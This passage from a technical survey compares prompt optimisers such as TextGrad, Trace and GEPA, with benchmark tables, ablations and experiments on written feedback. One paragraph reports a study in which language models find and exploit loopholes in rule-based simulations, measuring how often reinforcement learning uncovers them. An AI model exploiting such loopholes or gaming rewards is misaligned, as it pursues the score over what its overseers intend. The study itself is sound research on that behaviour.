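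Four prompts survived each round, which meant that up to 32 candidates competed for four places. Testing all of them on all the data would have been expensive. Pryzant and colleagues treated the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Under one of the rules they tried, the next prompt to test is the one with the highest value of

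$$Q_t(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(p)}},$$

where $Q_t(p)$ is the estimated score of prompt $p$ at step $t$, $N_t(p)$ is the amount of testing it has had, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, so a promising prompt isn't dropped after one unlucky batch, while clearly weak prompts use up little of the budget. Another rule, successive rejects, tests all the remaining prompts and drops the worst, then tests the rest on more examples and drops the worst again.

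The critiques determined which prompts entered this contest, but only the scores determined which ones survived it.

### TextGrad: passing critiques backwards

ProTeGi optimises a single prompt, so all criticism of the output applies to that prompt. In a program with several modules, criticism of the final answer has to reach prompts used several steps earlier. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) adapted a solution from neural network training, where the same problem arises with numerical feedback.

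If $x$ determines $y$, and $y$ determines the error $L$, the chain rule of calculus gives the effect of $x$ on the error:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}.$$

Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, applies this rule repeatedly, starting from the error and working back through the network. TextGrad keeps the notation but replaces the multiplication with a call to a language model:

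$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\left(x,\; y,\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\right).$$

Here $\partial L/\partial y$ is a written criticism of $y$. The model takes $x$, the $y$ produced from it and the criticism of $y$, and writes an explanation of how to improve $x$. This explanation is $\partial L/\partial x$, which can then serve as the criticism for the previous step.

On the Madeira question, the critiques might run as follows:

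- Answer: it gives the population of the parish, but the question asks about the archipelago.
- Summary: it should contain the population of the archipelago.
- Query: it should search for the archipelago.
- Query prompt: it should tell the module to name the wider region when the question asks about one.

Another model call then rewrites the query prompt based on the last critique. If a text affects the result through several later steps, TextGrad gathers the critiques from all of them, where calculus would add up the slopes. It also gathers the critiques from different questions in a batch. Each link between two steps needs at most one extra model call, so the number of calls in a turn grows with the size of the program.

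The analogy is loose, which matters for credit assignment. A weight that had no effect on the error has a gradient of zero, so backpropagation doesn't change it. TextGrad prompts a language model for ways to improve each text, and the model can usually suggest something, even if that text didn't contribute to the error. The answer module's prompt might gain a rule about checking place names even though the query module caused the failure. Critiques also have no magnitude, so a trivial complaint doesn't necessarily lead to a smaller change than a serious one.

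*How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) points out that TextGrad's backward pass critiques each input to a step without considering the step's other inputs. When a module answers a question using a summary, for example, whether the summary left out something important depends on the question. Later frameworks, including *LLM-AutoDiff* (2025), kept the backward pass and extended it to larger workflows, while *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* disputes the gradient analogy.

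These equations can work without a score, because the evaluation can be text. In their prompt-search experiments, however, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the new prompt on a validation set after each update from a batch of three questions, and adopted it only if it did better than the previous iteration's prompt.

### Trace: showing the optimiser the whole run

A critique that passes through several model calls can lose information at each one. Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024), in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, instead gave the optimiser the whole path from prompt to output at once. Their software library, Trace, records how each value in a run came from earlier ones, and their optimiser, OptoPrime, reads that record.

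Trace keeps only the part of the record that connects the adjustable parts to the output, and lays it out like a short computer program, since language models are good at debugging code. For the question-answering program, it might look roughly like this:

```
query     = write_query(query_prompt, question)
documents = search(query)
summary   = summarise(summary_prompt, documents)
answer    = reply(answer_prompt, question, summary)

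query:    population of the parish, 2011
answer:   the parish's population
feedback: the question asks about the whole archipelago
```

The full report would also contain the prompts, the other intermediate values and a description of each step. The feedback applies only to the output, so the optimiser model has to work out what that feedback implies for the prompts.

An arithmetic example from Cheng and colleagues shows why the record helps. The adjustable number $x$ is −1, the output is 6, and the feedback is that the output should be larger. This gives a direction for the output, but doesn't by itself show whether to raise or lower $x$. The record shows that the first step reverses the sign of $x$ and enlarges it, and that the later steps add to the result and multiply it, so making $x$ more negative will increase the output.

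OptoPrime makes one model call per update, however many steps the program has, but the call needs a longer input. Some of that length is unavoidable. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the information needed to find an improvement grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, so a critique of fixed length can't always contain it.

If the feedback is only a number, and the record doesn't show how the number arose, OptoPrime has little to base a suggestion on. It can therefore also keep a list of earlier parameters and the feedback on each, much like OPRO's list. The software applies any suggestion it can extract from the model's reply. It has no built-in acceptance test, so developers who want to reject bad updates have to add their own check.

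### GEPA's loop

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, edits prompts in response to written feedback, as the three methods before it do. But it also keeps a growing pool of candidates, each a complete set of prompts for the program, so Ren and colleagues class it as an evolutionary method. Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA beat both MIPROv2 and GRPO on average.

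```
pool = [starting program]
score the starting program on every validation question

while rollouts remain:
    parent = a candidate from the Pareto front of the pool
    module = the next module in rotation
    batch  = three training questions

    run parent on batch; collect traces, scores and feedback text
    new_prompt = optimiser model(module's prompt, traces,
                                 scores, feedback text)
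    child = copy of parent with new_prompt in that module
    run child on the same batch

    if child's average score > parent's average score:
        add child to pool
        score child on every validation question

return the candidate with the best average validation score
```

In GEPA, a developer writes a feedback function for each task by extending the ordinary metric, and this function returns both the score and the feedback text. For HotpotQA, the text lists the missing documents. For a task about following precise instructions, it lists the constraints that the response met and those that it broke. For a privacy task, where a trusted model has to get help from an untrusted one without leaking personal details, the text only splits the total score into one number for quality and another for leakage, but GEPA still counts this as written feedback.

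How the optimiser model uses this material also depends on its instructions. GEPA instructs it to infer a detailed task description, include any general strategy that worked, and copy "niche and domain specific factual information" into the new prompt, because the task model may not have access to that information later. GEPA's prompts therefore tend to read like notes from earlier attempts at the task.

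### One update, from start to finish

Suppose it is the query module's turn and the parent is the starting program. The batch contains three questions: the Madeira question, one about which album a certain song appears on, and one that the program already answers correctly. The scores are 0, 0 and 1.

The feedback on each question is that the search missed the article containing the answer, which was the article on Madeira for the first question and the one on the album for the second. The optimiser model reads this feedback alongside the search queries, which named the parish and the song, and finds that both queries were too narrow. It adds an instruction to the prompt to search for the larger place or work, with Madeira as an example.

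The program now runs on the same three questions. It finds both missing articles and answers the Madeira question correctly, but gives the album's title in a form that fails exact match. The scores are 1, 0 and 1, which raises the average from one third to two thirds, and the new candidate joins the pool.

A chance error on the third question would have kept the average at one third, and the software would have discarded a useful instruction. The test also uses the same three questions whose feedback the optimiser model has just read, so an instruction that only says to search for Madeira would pass too. Only testing on the validation questions can show that such an instruction doesn't help elsewhere.

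The small batch saves rollouts. Running the parent and the child on three questions each takes six rollouts, whereas a full validation on HotpotQA takes 300. GEPA's budget for that task with Qwen3 8B, an open model, was 6,871 rollouts. Even if every proposal had passed the first test, that would have been enough for only 21 new candidates. Agrawal and colleagues report that validation uses most of the budget, although those runs give the optimiser model no feedback.

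### Selection from the Pareto front

The simplest way to choose a parent is to take the candidate with the highest average score. In one run that Agrawal and colleagues illustrate, an optimiser following this rule found one improvement and then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine it. GEPA instead keeps every candidate that scores best, or ties for best, on at least one validation question. It then removes any candidate that another dominates, which means the other scores at least as well on every question and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front.

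Here is a small example with four validation questions:

| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting program) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

A is tied for best on question 1 but drops out because B dominates it. C has the same average as A but stays because it alone answers question 4. GEPA then picks a parent at random, weighting each remaining candidate by the number of questions on which it is best, so B has a three-in-four chance and C has a one-in-four chance. If C's prompts contain an insight that B's lack, the search can still develop it.

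This rule's weakness is that it relies on the noisiest measurements available. Each candidate answers each validation question only once, so a lucky guess on one hard question can keep a poor candidate on the front. This does limited damage because a poor parent wastes some turns, but the final choice depends on the average over all validation questions.

An optional step called merge combines candidates. If two candidates share an ancestor, and one has an improved query prompt while the other has an improved summary prompt, merge builds a program with both improved prompts. If both candidates have changed versions of the same prompt, merge takes the higher-scoring candidate's version. Merge uses the candidates' ancestry and scores but no written feedback.

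### Which module to edit

GEPA as published chooses the module to edit by rotation, before the optimiser model has read anything, so the feedback text can guide the edit but not the choice of module. Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless describe reflection as implicit credit assignment, in which the optimiser model attributes a success or failure to the modules responsible.

On the Madeira question, the update went well because it was the query module's turn. If it had been the answer module's turn, the optimiser model could have changed only the answer prompt, even if it had traced the fault to the search. It might have added an instruction to say when the summary doesn't cover the right place. That answer would be more honest but would still score 0, so the acceptance test would probably have discarded the edit. When only one of three modules is faulty, two turns in three go to modules that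 already work.

An advantage of rotation is that the search still reaches the query module even if the critic habitually blames the answer module, because every module gets a turn. But because modules are chosen by rotation, GEPA's results are evidence that a language model can use feedback to improve a given module, not that it can find the module that failed.

### What the optimiser sees and where the score decides

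OptoPrime applies every suggestion it can parse. The other methods, including those that base their edits on critiques, all use scores to decide what to keep or reinforce.

| Method | What it changes | What the optimiser model sees | Where the score decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | One prompt | Up to 20 earlier prompts with their scores, and three solved questions | Which prompts stay on the list, and which one wins |
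| MIPROv2 | Instructions and worked examples for every module | Summaries of the data and the program, and examples from successful runs | Which runs supply examples, which combinations to try, and which one wins |
| GRPO | The task model's weights | Nothing, as there is no optimiser model | How strongly to encourage or discourage each output |
| ProTeGi | One prompt | The prompt and a few errors, then a critique | Which four prompts survive each round |
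| TextGrad | Any text in the program, including prompts | The current text and the critiques from later steps | Whether a new prompt replaces the old one, in the prompt-search experiments |
| Trace with OptoPrime | Prompts, code and other settings | The record of the run, feedback on the output and, optionally, earlier attempts | Nowhere, unless the developer adds a check |
| GEPA | One module's prompt per turn | That prompt, with traces, scores and feedback text from three questions | Whether a new prompt joins the pool, which candidates become parents, and which one wins |

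## Comparisons of whole optimisers

When one complete optimiser outscores another, a developer learns which to use for a similar model, task and budget. The result is weaker evidence about written feedback, because the two optimisers usually also differ in what they change, how they search and what data they use. Agrawal and colleagues' evaluation of GEPA has this weakness, but it is worth examining closely because it compares GEPA with both score-only optimisers and others that use text, in enough detail to work out where the gains came from.

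### GEPA's scores on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues used six tasks, which were HotpotQA, PUPA (the privacy task), HoVer, IFBench, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math. In HoVer, the program must find all the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as mentioning a word at least three times. Its test questions include kinds of instruction that don't appear in the training questions. AIME-2025 is an American mathematics competition, and LiveBench-Math is a regularly updated set of maths questions. The training sets were small, from 45 questions for AIME to 150 for HotpotQA, HoVer and IFBench.

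To set GEPA's budget, Agrawal and colleagues counted the rollouts that MIPROv2 used on each task and capped GEPA at about the same number. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts on every task. For GEPA and MIPROv2, the optimiser model was the same as the task model. The scores with Qwen3 8B, out of 100, were:

| Task | GEPA's rollouts | Starting prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6,871 | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 |
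| HoVer | 7,051 | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 |
| IFBench | 3,593 | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 |
| PUPA | 2,426 | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 |
| AIME-2025 | 1,839 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 1,839 | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 |
| Average | 3,936 | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 on all six tasks and GRPO on five. Depending on the task, it needed between 243 and 1,179 rollouts to match GRPO's best validation score, and it called the optimiser model only 17 to 90 times in a whole run. GRPO won on AIME-2025, by 38% to 32%. That test has 30 problems, each answered five times, so GRPO got 57 answers right and GEPA 48. With so few problems, the difference could easily be due to chance.

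Almost all of GEPA's average lead over GRPO comes from two tasks. GEPA was 19 points ahead on HotpotQA and nearly 14 ahead on HoVer, but its lead on the other four tasks averages less than 1 point. These two are also the tasks where GEPA's feedback named the articles the program had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score for the whole run. The pattern fits the theory that feedback helps most when it shows where a multi-step program went wrong. But GEPA also had access to the right answers for an intermediate step, and GRPO did not. A separate reward for each article found would have given GRPO much of the same information in numerical form.

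### The same feedback, different results

GRPO changes weights instead of prompts, so GEPA's lead over it could come from the kind of feedback, from what is being changed, or from both. GRPO may also be a weak baseline here. After 24,000 rollouts it had gained 1 point on HotpotQA, and on IFBench it finished below the starting prompts. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects with GRPO use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. To save money, they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, though full training on a shorter version of HoVer left a similar gap between GEPA and GRPO.

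The experiments with GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, are more informative about feedback, since every optimiser in them changes only prompts.

| Task | Starting prompts | Trace | TextGrad | MIPROv2, instructions only | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.00 | 60.33 | 62.33 | 38.00 | 58.00 | 69.00 |
| HoVer | 46.33 | 46.00 | 47.67 | 51.33 | 48.33 | 51.67 |
| IFBench | 47.79 | 51.19 | 48.64 | 52.04 | 49.15 | 52.72 |
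| PUPA | 78.57 | 74.18 | 85.68 | 91.85 | 83.37 | 94.47 |
| AIME-2025 | 49.33 | 45.33 | 46.67 | 48.67 | 51.33 | 59.33 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 60.74 | 63.84 | 60.97 | 61.84 | 64.13 |
| Average | 53.03 | 56.30 | 59.14 | 57.14 | 58.67 | 65.22 |

Agrawal and colleagues gave Trace and TextGrad the same metric, feedback functions and rollout budget as GEPA. On average, Trace gained 3.3 points, TextGrad gained 6.1, and MIPROv2, which doesn't use written feedback, gained 5.6. Written feedback alone therefore gave no dependable advantage over scores, and something else must explain why GEPA gained 6 points more than TextGrad. One possible explanation is the feedback's format, because neither Trace nor TextGrad accepts separate feedback for each module, and Agrawal and colleagues had to supply it in another form. The other obvious explanation is GEPA's search.

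The version of MIPROv2 that writes only instructions, without worked examples, is the closest score-based match to GEPA, which also writes instructions. It came within about 3 points of GEPA on four of the six tasks. It made no progress on HotpotQA, where GEPA gained 31 points, and that task accounts for nearly two thirds of the average gap between them.

Agrawal and colleagues measured the effect of the search by changing the rule that picks which candidate to revise next while keeping the feedback the same. They used Qwen3 8B on four tasks and left out the two maths sets.

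| Which candidates GEPA revises | Average score | Gain over the starting prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Those on the Pareto front | 61.28 | 12.44 |
| Always the one with the best average | 54.89 | 6.05 |
| The best four | 53.95 | 5.11 |

Greedy selection, which always revises the best candidate, halves GEPA's gain. MIPROv2 averages 55.11 on the same four tasks, based on the scores in the first table. Even with written feedback, GEPA with greedy selection therefore did no better than MIPROv2, which had none.

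The paper's other ablation switches merging on, which lowered the average with Qwen3 8B from 54.85 to 52.40, mainly because IFBench fell to 28.23, well below the starting prompts' score. With GPT-4.1 Mini, merging raised the average from 65.22 to 66.36. Merging uses no written feedback, so it is another part of the optimiser that can move the final score by a point or two in either direction independently of feedback.

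The appendices contain no run of GEPA without feedback text, the ablation most relevant here. They describe feedback text for four of the six tasks and none for AIME-2025 or LiveBench-Math. For PUPA, one of those four, the text is only the total score split into two numbers. GEPA nevertheless gained 10 points on AIME-2025 and 16 on PUPA with GPT-4.1 Mini. These were not score-only runs, because the optimiser model still had access to the task model's reasoning and outputs, but they show that GEPA can make large gains without an informative critique from the evaluator.

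### Separating the signal from the target

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *TRPrompt* (Nica, Zakazov and colleagues, 2025) showed that written feedback can be used to update model weights as well as prompts.

| Signal | Changes prompts | Changes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Score | OPRO, MIPROv2 | GRPO |
| Text | ProTeGi, TextGrad, Trace, GEPA | Text2Grad, TRPrompt |

A comparison within one column holds the target fixed and tests the signal. A comparison within one row does the reverse.

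Text2Grad trains the model that does the task. GPT-4o first writes critiques of sample outputs and marks the phrases that each critique praises or faults. A smaller model learns to do the same. During training, every token in a praised phrase gets a reward of +1, every token in a faulted phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. Text2Grad updates the model with a version of PPO, the reinforcement-learning method from which GRPO was derived. Wang and colleagues report that, on summarisation, programming and question answering, Text2Grad beat both PPO with a single score and methods that use critiques only in prompts.

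This is evidence for detailed feedback, but the critique is converted into a list of numbers before it is used to update the weights. Wang and colleagues' theoretical argument also concerns the location of feedback, not its language. It compares placing rewards on the relevant tokens with adding up the same rewards at the end of the output. With typical settings, a reward 20 tokens before the end counts for nearly three times as much when it is placed on its own token. The critic found 71% of the faulty tokens in code but only 22% in question answering, so even incomplete information about where an error lies may be useful.

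TRPrompt leaves the task model alone and trains a second model to write a separate prompt for each maths question. It repeats three steps:

1. The prompt writer produces prompts, the task model answers with them, and a third model, which has the correct answers, criticises each prompt.
2. Training teaches the prompt writer to reproduce each prompt when given the question and the critique that the prompt received.
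3. TextGrad searches for the critique that, when given to the prompt writer, leads to the best prompts. It is usually a description of what a good prompt should do.

Nica and colleagues compared TRPrompt with QPO and Prompt-OIRL, two methods that train on numerical rewards, and with the fixed instruction "Let's think step by step". All the models in TRPrompt's main loop were copies of Llama 3 8B.

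| Method | GSM8K | GSMHard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 85.59% | 27.98% | 39.35% |
| Prompt-OIRL | 84.53% | 28.61% | 21.31% |
| QPO, from 500 expert prompts | 86.05% | 30.80% | 37.31% |
| TRPrompt | 84.53% | 31.76% | 41.37% |

TRPrompt's lead over QPO on GSMHard is about three questions. Its lead on MATH is more reliable because that test has 3,369 questions, but the two score-trained methods are weak baselines there, since the fixed instruction also beat them both. On GSM8K, the easiest set, TRPrompt did slightly worse than the fixed instruction. Nica and colleagues suggest that most of the critiques were positive and gave the prompt writer little to learn from.

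TRPrompt also relies on scores more than its place in the table suggests, because the TextGrad step compares critiques by their results on validation questions. When Nica and colleagues removed that step and trained on the critiques alone, accuracy fell with each round on all three datasets.

*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) combines the two signals differently. Its prompt writer, a model with 9 billion parameters, reads ten of the task model's attempts, each marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt for the whole task. GRPO then trains the writer using only the accuracy of its prompts. The untrained writer read the same kind of material, so the difference between the two shows what the training added. On Enigmata, a set of puzzles, the untrained writer's prompts gained 5.5 points over the baseline and the trained writer's gained 16.8. On PlanBench, a set of block-stacking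 problems, the untrained writer's prompts gained 17.1 points and the trained writer's gained 41.4.

The trained writer also beat GEPA and TextGrad on two of three benchmarks, although both used a much stronger optimiser model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the third, PlanBench, it scored 46.6%, behind GEPA at 50.8% and TextGrad at 51.5%. Training the writer took 12,800 candidate prompts, each tested on ten questions, so it makes sense only for someone who will reuse the writer. The result suggests that a model's skill at reading traces is a bottleneck, and that training on scores can improve that skill.

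Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison for the target in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated settings with written rules. A model proposes strategies, a simulator scores the outcomes, and a new rule closes each loophole the model exploits. They measured what share of the known loopholes each method found. All the methods had the same rollout budget, but only reinforcement learning changed the model's weights.

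| Method | Rules from real cases | Invented rules | Invented rules in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of samples | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting, with the new rules added | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| EvoPrompt, which combines and mutates candidates | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Reinforcement learning clearly performed best on the rules from real cases, roughly matched EvoPrompt on the invented ones, and did worse than plain sampling in the fictional worlds. In one setting, its score was 25 times as high as that of repeated prompting. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns against assuming that this ratio holds generally, and the results in the table support that caution.

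Chang and Chen (2026) likewise found in *Naive Prompt Optimization* that whether it is better to optimise the prompt or the weights depends on the task. In interactive games, GRPO beat prompt search on some of the tasks that were less suited to prompting. Wahi distinguishes three possible reasons for results like these: one method may be able to produce behaviour that the other cannot, it may search more efficiently, or its feedback may contain more information. Either of the last two could explain GEPA's quick progress against GRPO. A win for GRPO could mean that no prompt would produce the behaviour, or only that the search didn't find one.

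### Simpler search against GEPA

Two studies from 2026 examined the components of GEPA's design in different ways. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, removed nearly all of them, including the written feedback. In this control, a language model sees a few randomly chosen training examples and writes a prompt. The software tests the prompt on 15 to 50 validation questions and keeps it if it is the best so far. The model writes the next prompt from a new set of examples alone, so it never sees failed runs, critiques or its earlier prompts.

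Chen also reran GEPA on its original six tasks with the published settings.

| Task | Rollouts, GEPA | Rollouts, control | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | Qwen3 8B, control | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6,871 | 1,020 | 63.33 | 61.33 | 65.00 | 59.00 |
| HoVer | 7,051 | 7,068 | 53.33 | 56.67 | 49.67 | 54.67 |
| IFBench | 3,593 | 620 | 40.65 | 43.88 | 49.83 | 51.53 |
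| PUPA | 2,426 | 920 | 87.57 | 90.02 | 90.10 | 94.09 |
| AIME-2025 | 1,839 | 320 | 59.33 | 55.33 | 48.00 | 48.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 1,839 | 620 | 70.57 | 65.08 | 64.21 | 59.52 |
| Average | 3,936 | 1,761 | 62.46 | 62.05 | 61.14 | 61.14 |

GEPA again improved on the starting prompts, by about 11 points with each model, and beat MIPROv2 on average. But the control did equally well with less than half the rollouts. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the control cost an average of $7.70 per task, against $11.34 for GEPA. On this evidence, an optimiser can match GEPA's overall gains on these six tasks without written feedback.

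The averages are equal, but each method led on some tasks. GEPA led on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math with both models, while the control led on HoVer, IFBench and PUPA. The theory favours written feedback most on HotpotQA, yet even there the control raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 36.10 to 59.00 with only 20 candidate prompts, about four fifths of GEPA's gain. A lack of critiques therefore can't be the only reason MIPROv2 failed to improve its HotpotQA instructions at all in the original study.

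Chen then gave the control 6,120 rollouts on HotpotQA. Its score with GPT-4.1 Mini rose to 63.67, just over 1 point behind GEPA, but its score with Qwen3 8B fell to 60.33, 3 points behind. These were single runs on 300 questions, so gaps of this size could be noise. If GEPA's remaining advantage is real, it could come from the lists of missing articles or from another part of GEPA, as Chen acknowledges.

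Sampling more prompts had mixed effects elsewhere. On HoVer, the control scored only 45.67 with GPT-4.1 Mini on 620 rollouts, and it needed a budget as large as GEPA's to outscore it. On LiveBench-Math, a larger budget raised the validation score but lowered the test score. With more candidates, the top score on a small set of questions is more likely to be due to luck. It is unclear whether feedback protects against this, since GEPA also chooses its final prompt by validation score.

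Chang and Chen kept the feedback but simplified the search. Their optimiser has one current prompt, with no pool of candidates or Pareto front. A teacher model (the optimiser model) repeatedly revises the prompt after reading feedback from rollouts. This method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. They conclude that a teacher's reasoning can partly replace elaborate search.

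The strength of the optimiser model may explain why studies disagree about the Pareto front. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, where Qwen3 8B wrote the prompts, greedy selection halved the gain. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) found little difference between GEPA with and without Pareto selection, and built its own method on the greedy version. It used a much larger task model, gpt-oss-120b, on tasks that included web browsing and customer service. A weak optimiser model may need a varied pool of prompts because it makes more bad revisions and has to recover from them. The tasks also differed between the studies, so this is only a plausible explanation.

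*FAPO* (2026) tested an automated optimiser against GEPA on six benchmarks with three task models. The optimiser won 9 of the 12 comparisons in which it changed only prompts. GEPA won the other three, all on AIME, but *FAPO* treats that result as inconclusive because its own optimiser's gains and losses there against the starting prompts were within the noise. On HoVer and IFBench, the optimiser also changed the program, for instance by adding search steps to HoVer's retrieval chain. Its wins on those two benchmarks can't be evidence for better feedback on prompts, because GEPA had to work with the original program.

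GEPA combines written feedback with a Pareto search. Greedy GEPA keeps the feedback but simplifies the search, as does Chang and Chen's method, and Chen's control has neither. Neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Chen ran GEPA's full search with only the feedback text removed, so their scores can't be used to calculate how many of GEPA's points come from that text.

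## Experiments that change only the feedback

An experimenter can measure what written feedback contributes by keeping the optimiser fixed and changing only the feedback it receives. Several groups have run versions of this experiment, though few of them optimised prompts. For comparison, some gave the optimiser only scores, some gave it one bit indicating better or worse, and some gave it no feedback, so an effect is hard to interpret without knowing exactly what feedback they removed.

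### Slopes for a hidden function

Nie and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind between June and September 2023. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find the lowest point of a hidden function of two numbers. At each of ten steps, the model proposed a pair of numbers after reading its earlier guesses and the function's value at each. They used four standard test functions and ran ten trials per condition. None of the functions had its lowest point at (0, 0), because the models tended to guess that pair immediately.

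One of the four was the Booth function,

$$J(x_1,x_2)=(x_1+2x_2-7)^2+(2x_1+x_2-5)^2,$$

which has its lowest value, 0, at (1, 3). After a guess of (0, 0), the four conditions would look roughly like this:

| Condition | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Score only | The value at (0, 0) is 74 |
| Non-directional | The same, and that it should change $x_2$ |
| Directional | The same, and slopes showing that the value falls as either number rises |
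| Model-written | The same, and advice that the model itself wrote after looking over the earlier guesses |

Both models searched better with feedback than with values alone. Their final guesses were about as good as those of ordinary gradient descent with a tuned step size. Without feedback, GPT-3.5 often failed to find the lowest point, while GPT-4 could make steady progress. GPT-4 also got more out of vague feedback. Nevertheless, its final guesses were further from the optimum than GPT-3.5's. Nie and colleagues suggest that this is because the models chose their own step sizes and had only ten steps.

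The directional feedback here is two exact slopes, so the result is more about the information in the feedback than its format. Real critiques will be less reliable than these slopes.

The model-written advice is more relevant to prompt search. It helped less than the true slopes but clearly more than no feedback. The same model had written the advice from the same list of guesses and values, so it contained no new facts about the function, and the gain must have come from the extra step of working out a direction before choosing a point. Some of the benefit that other studies attribute to written feedback could come from the same step.

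In a second experiment, Nie and colleagues optimised prompts for the poems, which had to have exactly 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables in every line. The optimiser read the syllable feedback and wrote advice for the model writing the poems. The advice improved reliably on all four tasks, while Reflexion, an earlier method in which an agent writes notes on its own mistakes, was not guaranteed to improve. But the optimiser also discarded any advice that lowered the score, and Reflexion did not. Because the experiment compares two optimisers, it can't show whether the syllable counts helped more than a score alone would have.

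### Critiques and the reasoning that comes with them

In *CriSPO*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the feedback while optimising prompts for summarisation. CriSPO adds a critic to OPRO's list of scored prompts. The critic compares each prompt's summaries with human-written ones. It chooses aspects to judge, such as length or style, and writes a criticism and a suggested edit for each. The optimiser reads these along with the scores. It also reasons step by step about why some prompts did better than others before writing a new one.

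The metric, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with the reference. A summary could score low because it is too long, too formal or about the wrong details. For one conversation, the reference summary was just "Ralph told Andrew a joke." OPRO's best prompt produced two sentences that retold the joke and described Andrew's reaction. CriSPO's best prompt asked for a single sentence with only the two most important facts. A critic model that has seen a few references can suggest such an instruction immediately, whereas an optimiser with only scores has to find it by trial and error.

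He and colleagues removed the critiques, the reasoning step, or both, and ran each version three times with Claude Instant on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations. These are the average ROUGE-1 scores:

| | With step-by-step reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With critiques | 44.4 | 43.9 |
| Without critiques | 42.8 | 37.4 |

Critiques added 6.5 points for an optimiser that didn't reason first, but only 1.6 for one that did, which is within the variation between runs. Reasoning added 5.4 points without critiques and 0.5 with them. On this task, then, either one could largely replace the other. This fits the result with model-written advice on numerical functions. It also means that removing the critic from an optimiser with no other reasoning step removes both the facts in the critique and the thinking that went into it.

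The kind of critique mattered about as much as whether there was one. When the critic compared the summaries in general terms rather than aspect by aspect, the score was 41.1, lower than the 42.8 with no critique. With three runs per condition this gap could be chance, but there is no sign that the general critiques helped. He and colleagues found them too general to act on. A fixed list scored 44.5 and worked as well as letting the critic choose the aspects.

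Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, also found that the form of a diagnosis matters. They optimised playbooks, which are lists of short rules that an agent reads before it starts a task. In their basic loop, a simplified version of a method called ACE, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the trace of one failed task, diagnoses the failure and edits the rules. They then added one component at a time. Two small agents and four test sets gave eight settings:

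- AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate apps, at two levels of difficulty
- BrowseComp+, a set of web research questions
- RewardBench2, in which the model has to rank responses by quality.

One addition was a form in which the critic had to classify the failure as the result of a gap in the rules, chance or a task that was too hard, and then give the root cause and the missing rule. The form supplied no new evidence about the failure, but the loop with the form scored higher than the basic loop in seven of the eight settings, and by an average of 3.5 points across all eight.

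### Molecules and a better-or-worse bit

Lee and colleagues tested Feedback Descent, the method with the convergence argument, most thoroughly on molecules. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, so a language model can edit it like any other text. The search starts from three simple molecules, such as benzene. At each step, the model reads earlier molecules with the feedback on them and proposes a new one. The score is

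$$s = -\text{Vina} - 10\,(1-\text{QED}),$$

where Vina is an estimate of how strongly the molecule binds to a chosen protein (more negative is stronger) and QED rates its resemblance to a usable drug from 0 to 1.

Much of the "textual" feedback in this experiment is data. Chemistry software lists dozens of properties of each molecule, such as its mass and number of rings, along with details of the binding estimate and similar known compounds. The model also reads background information on the protein.

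Lee and colleagues compared this full feedback with three reduced conditions. In one, the model learned only whether each new molecule was better than the last. In another, it received no feedback, and the software kept the best of many independent proposals. In the third, the software shuffled the feedback so that it described the wrong molecules. The columns after the average show the results for each of the six target proteins.

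| Feedback | Average | ADRB1 | PGR | PPARA | PPARG | CDK2 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.91 | 10.62 | 9.62 | 9.92 | 10.19 | 9.80 | 9.30 |
| Better or worse | 8.17 | 5.86 | 8.78 | 8.51 | 8.00 | 9.44 | 8.42 |
| None | 8.13 | 6.19 | 8.62 | 8.23 | 8.63 | 8.30 | 8.79 |
| Shuffled | 7.81 | 6.60 | 8.39 | 8.28 | 6.78 | 8.79 | 7.99 |

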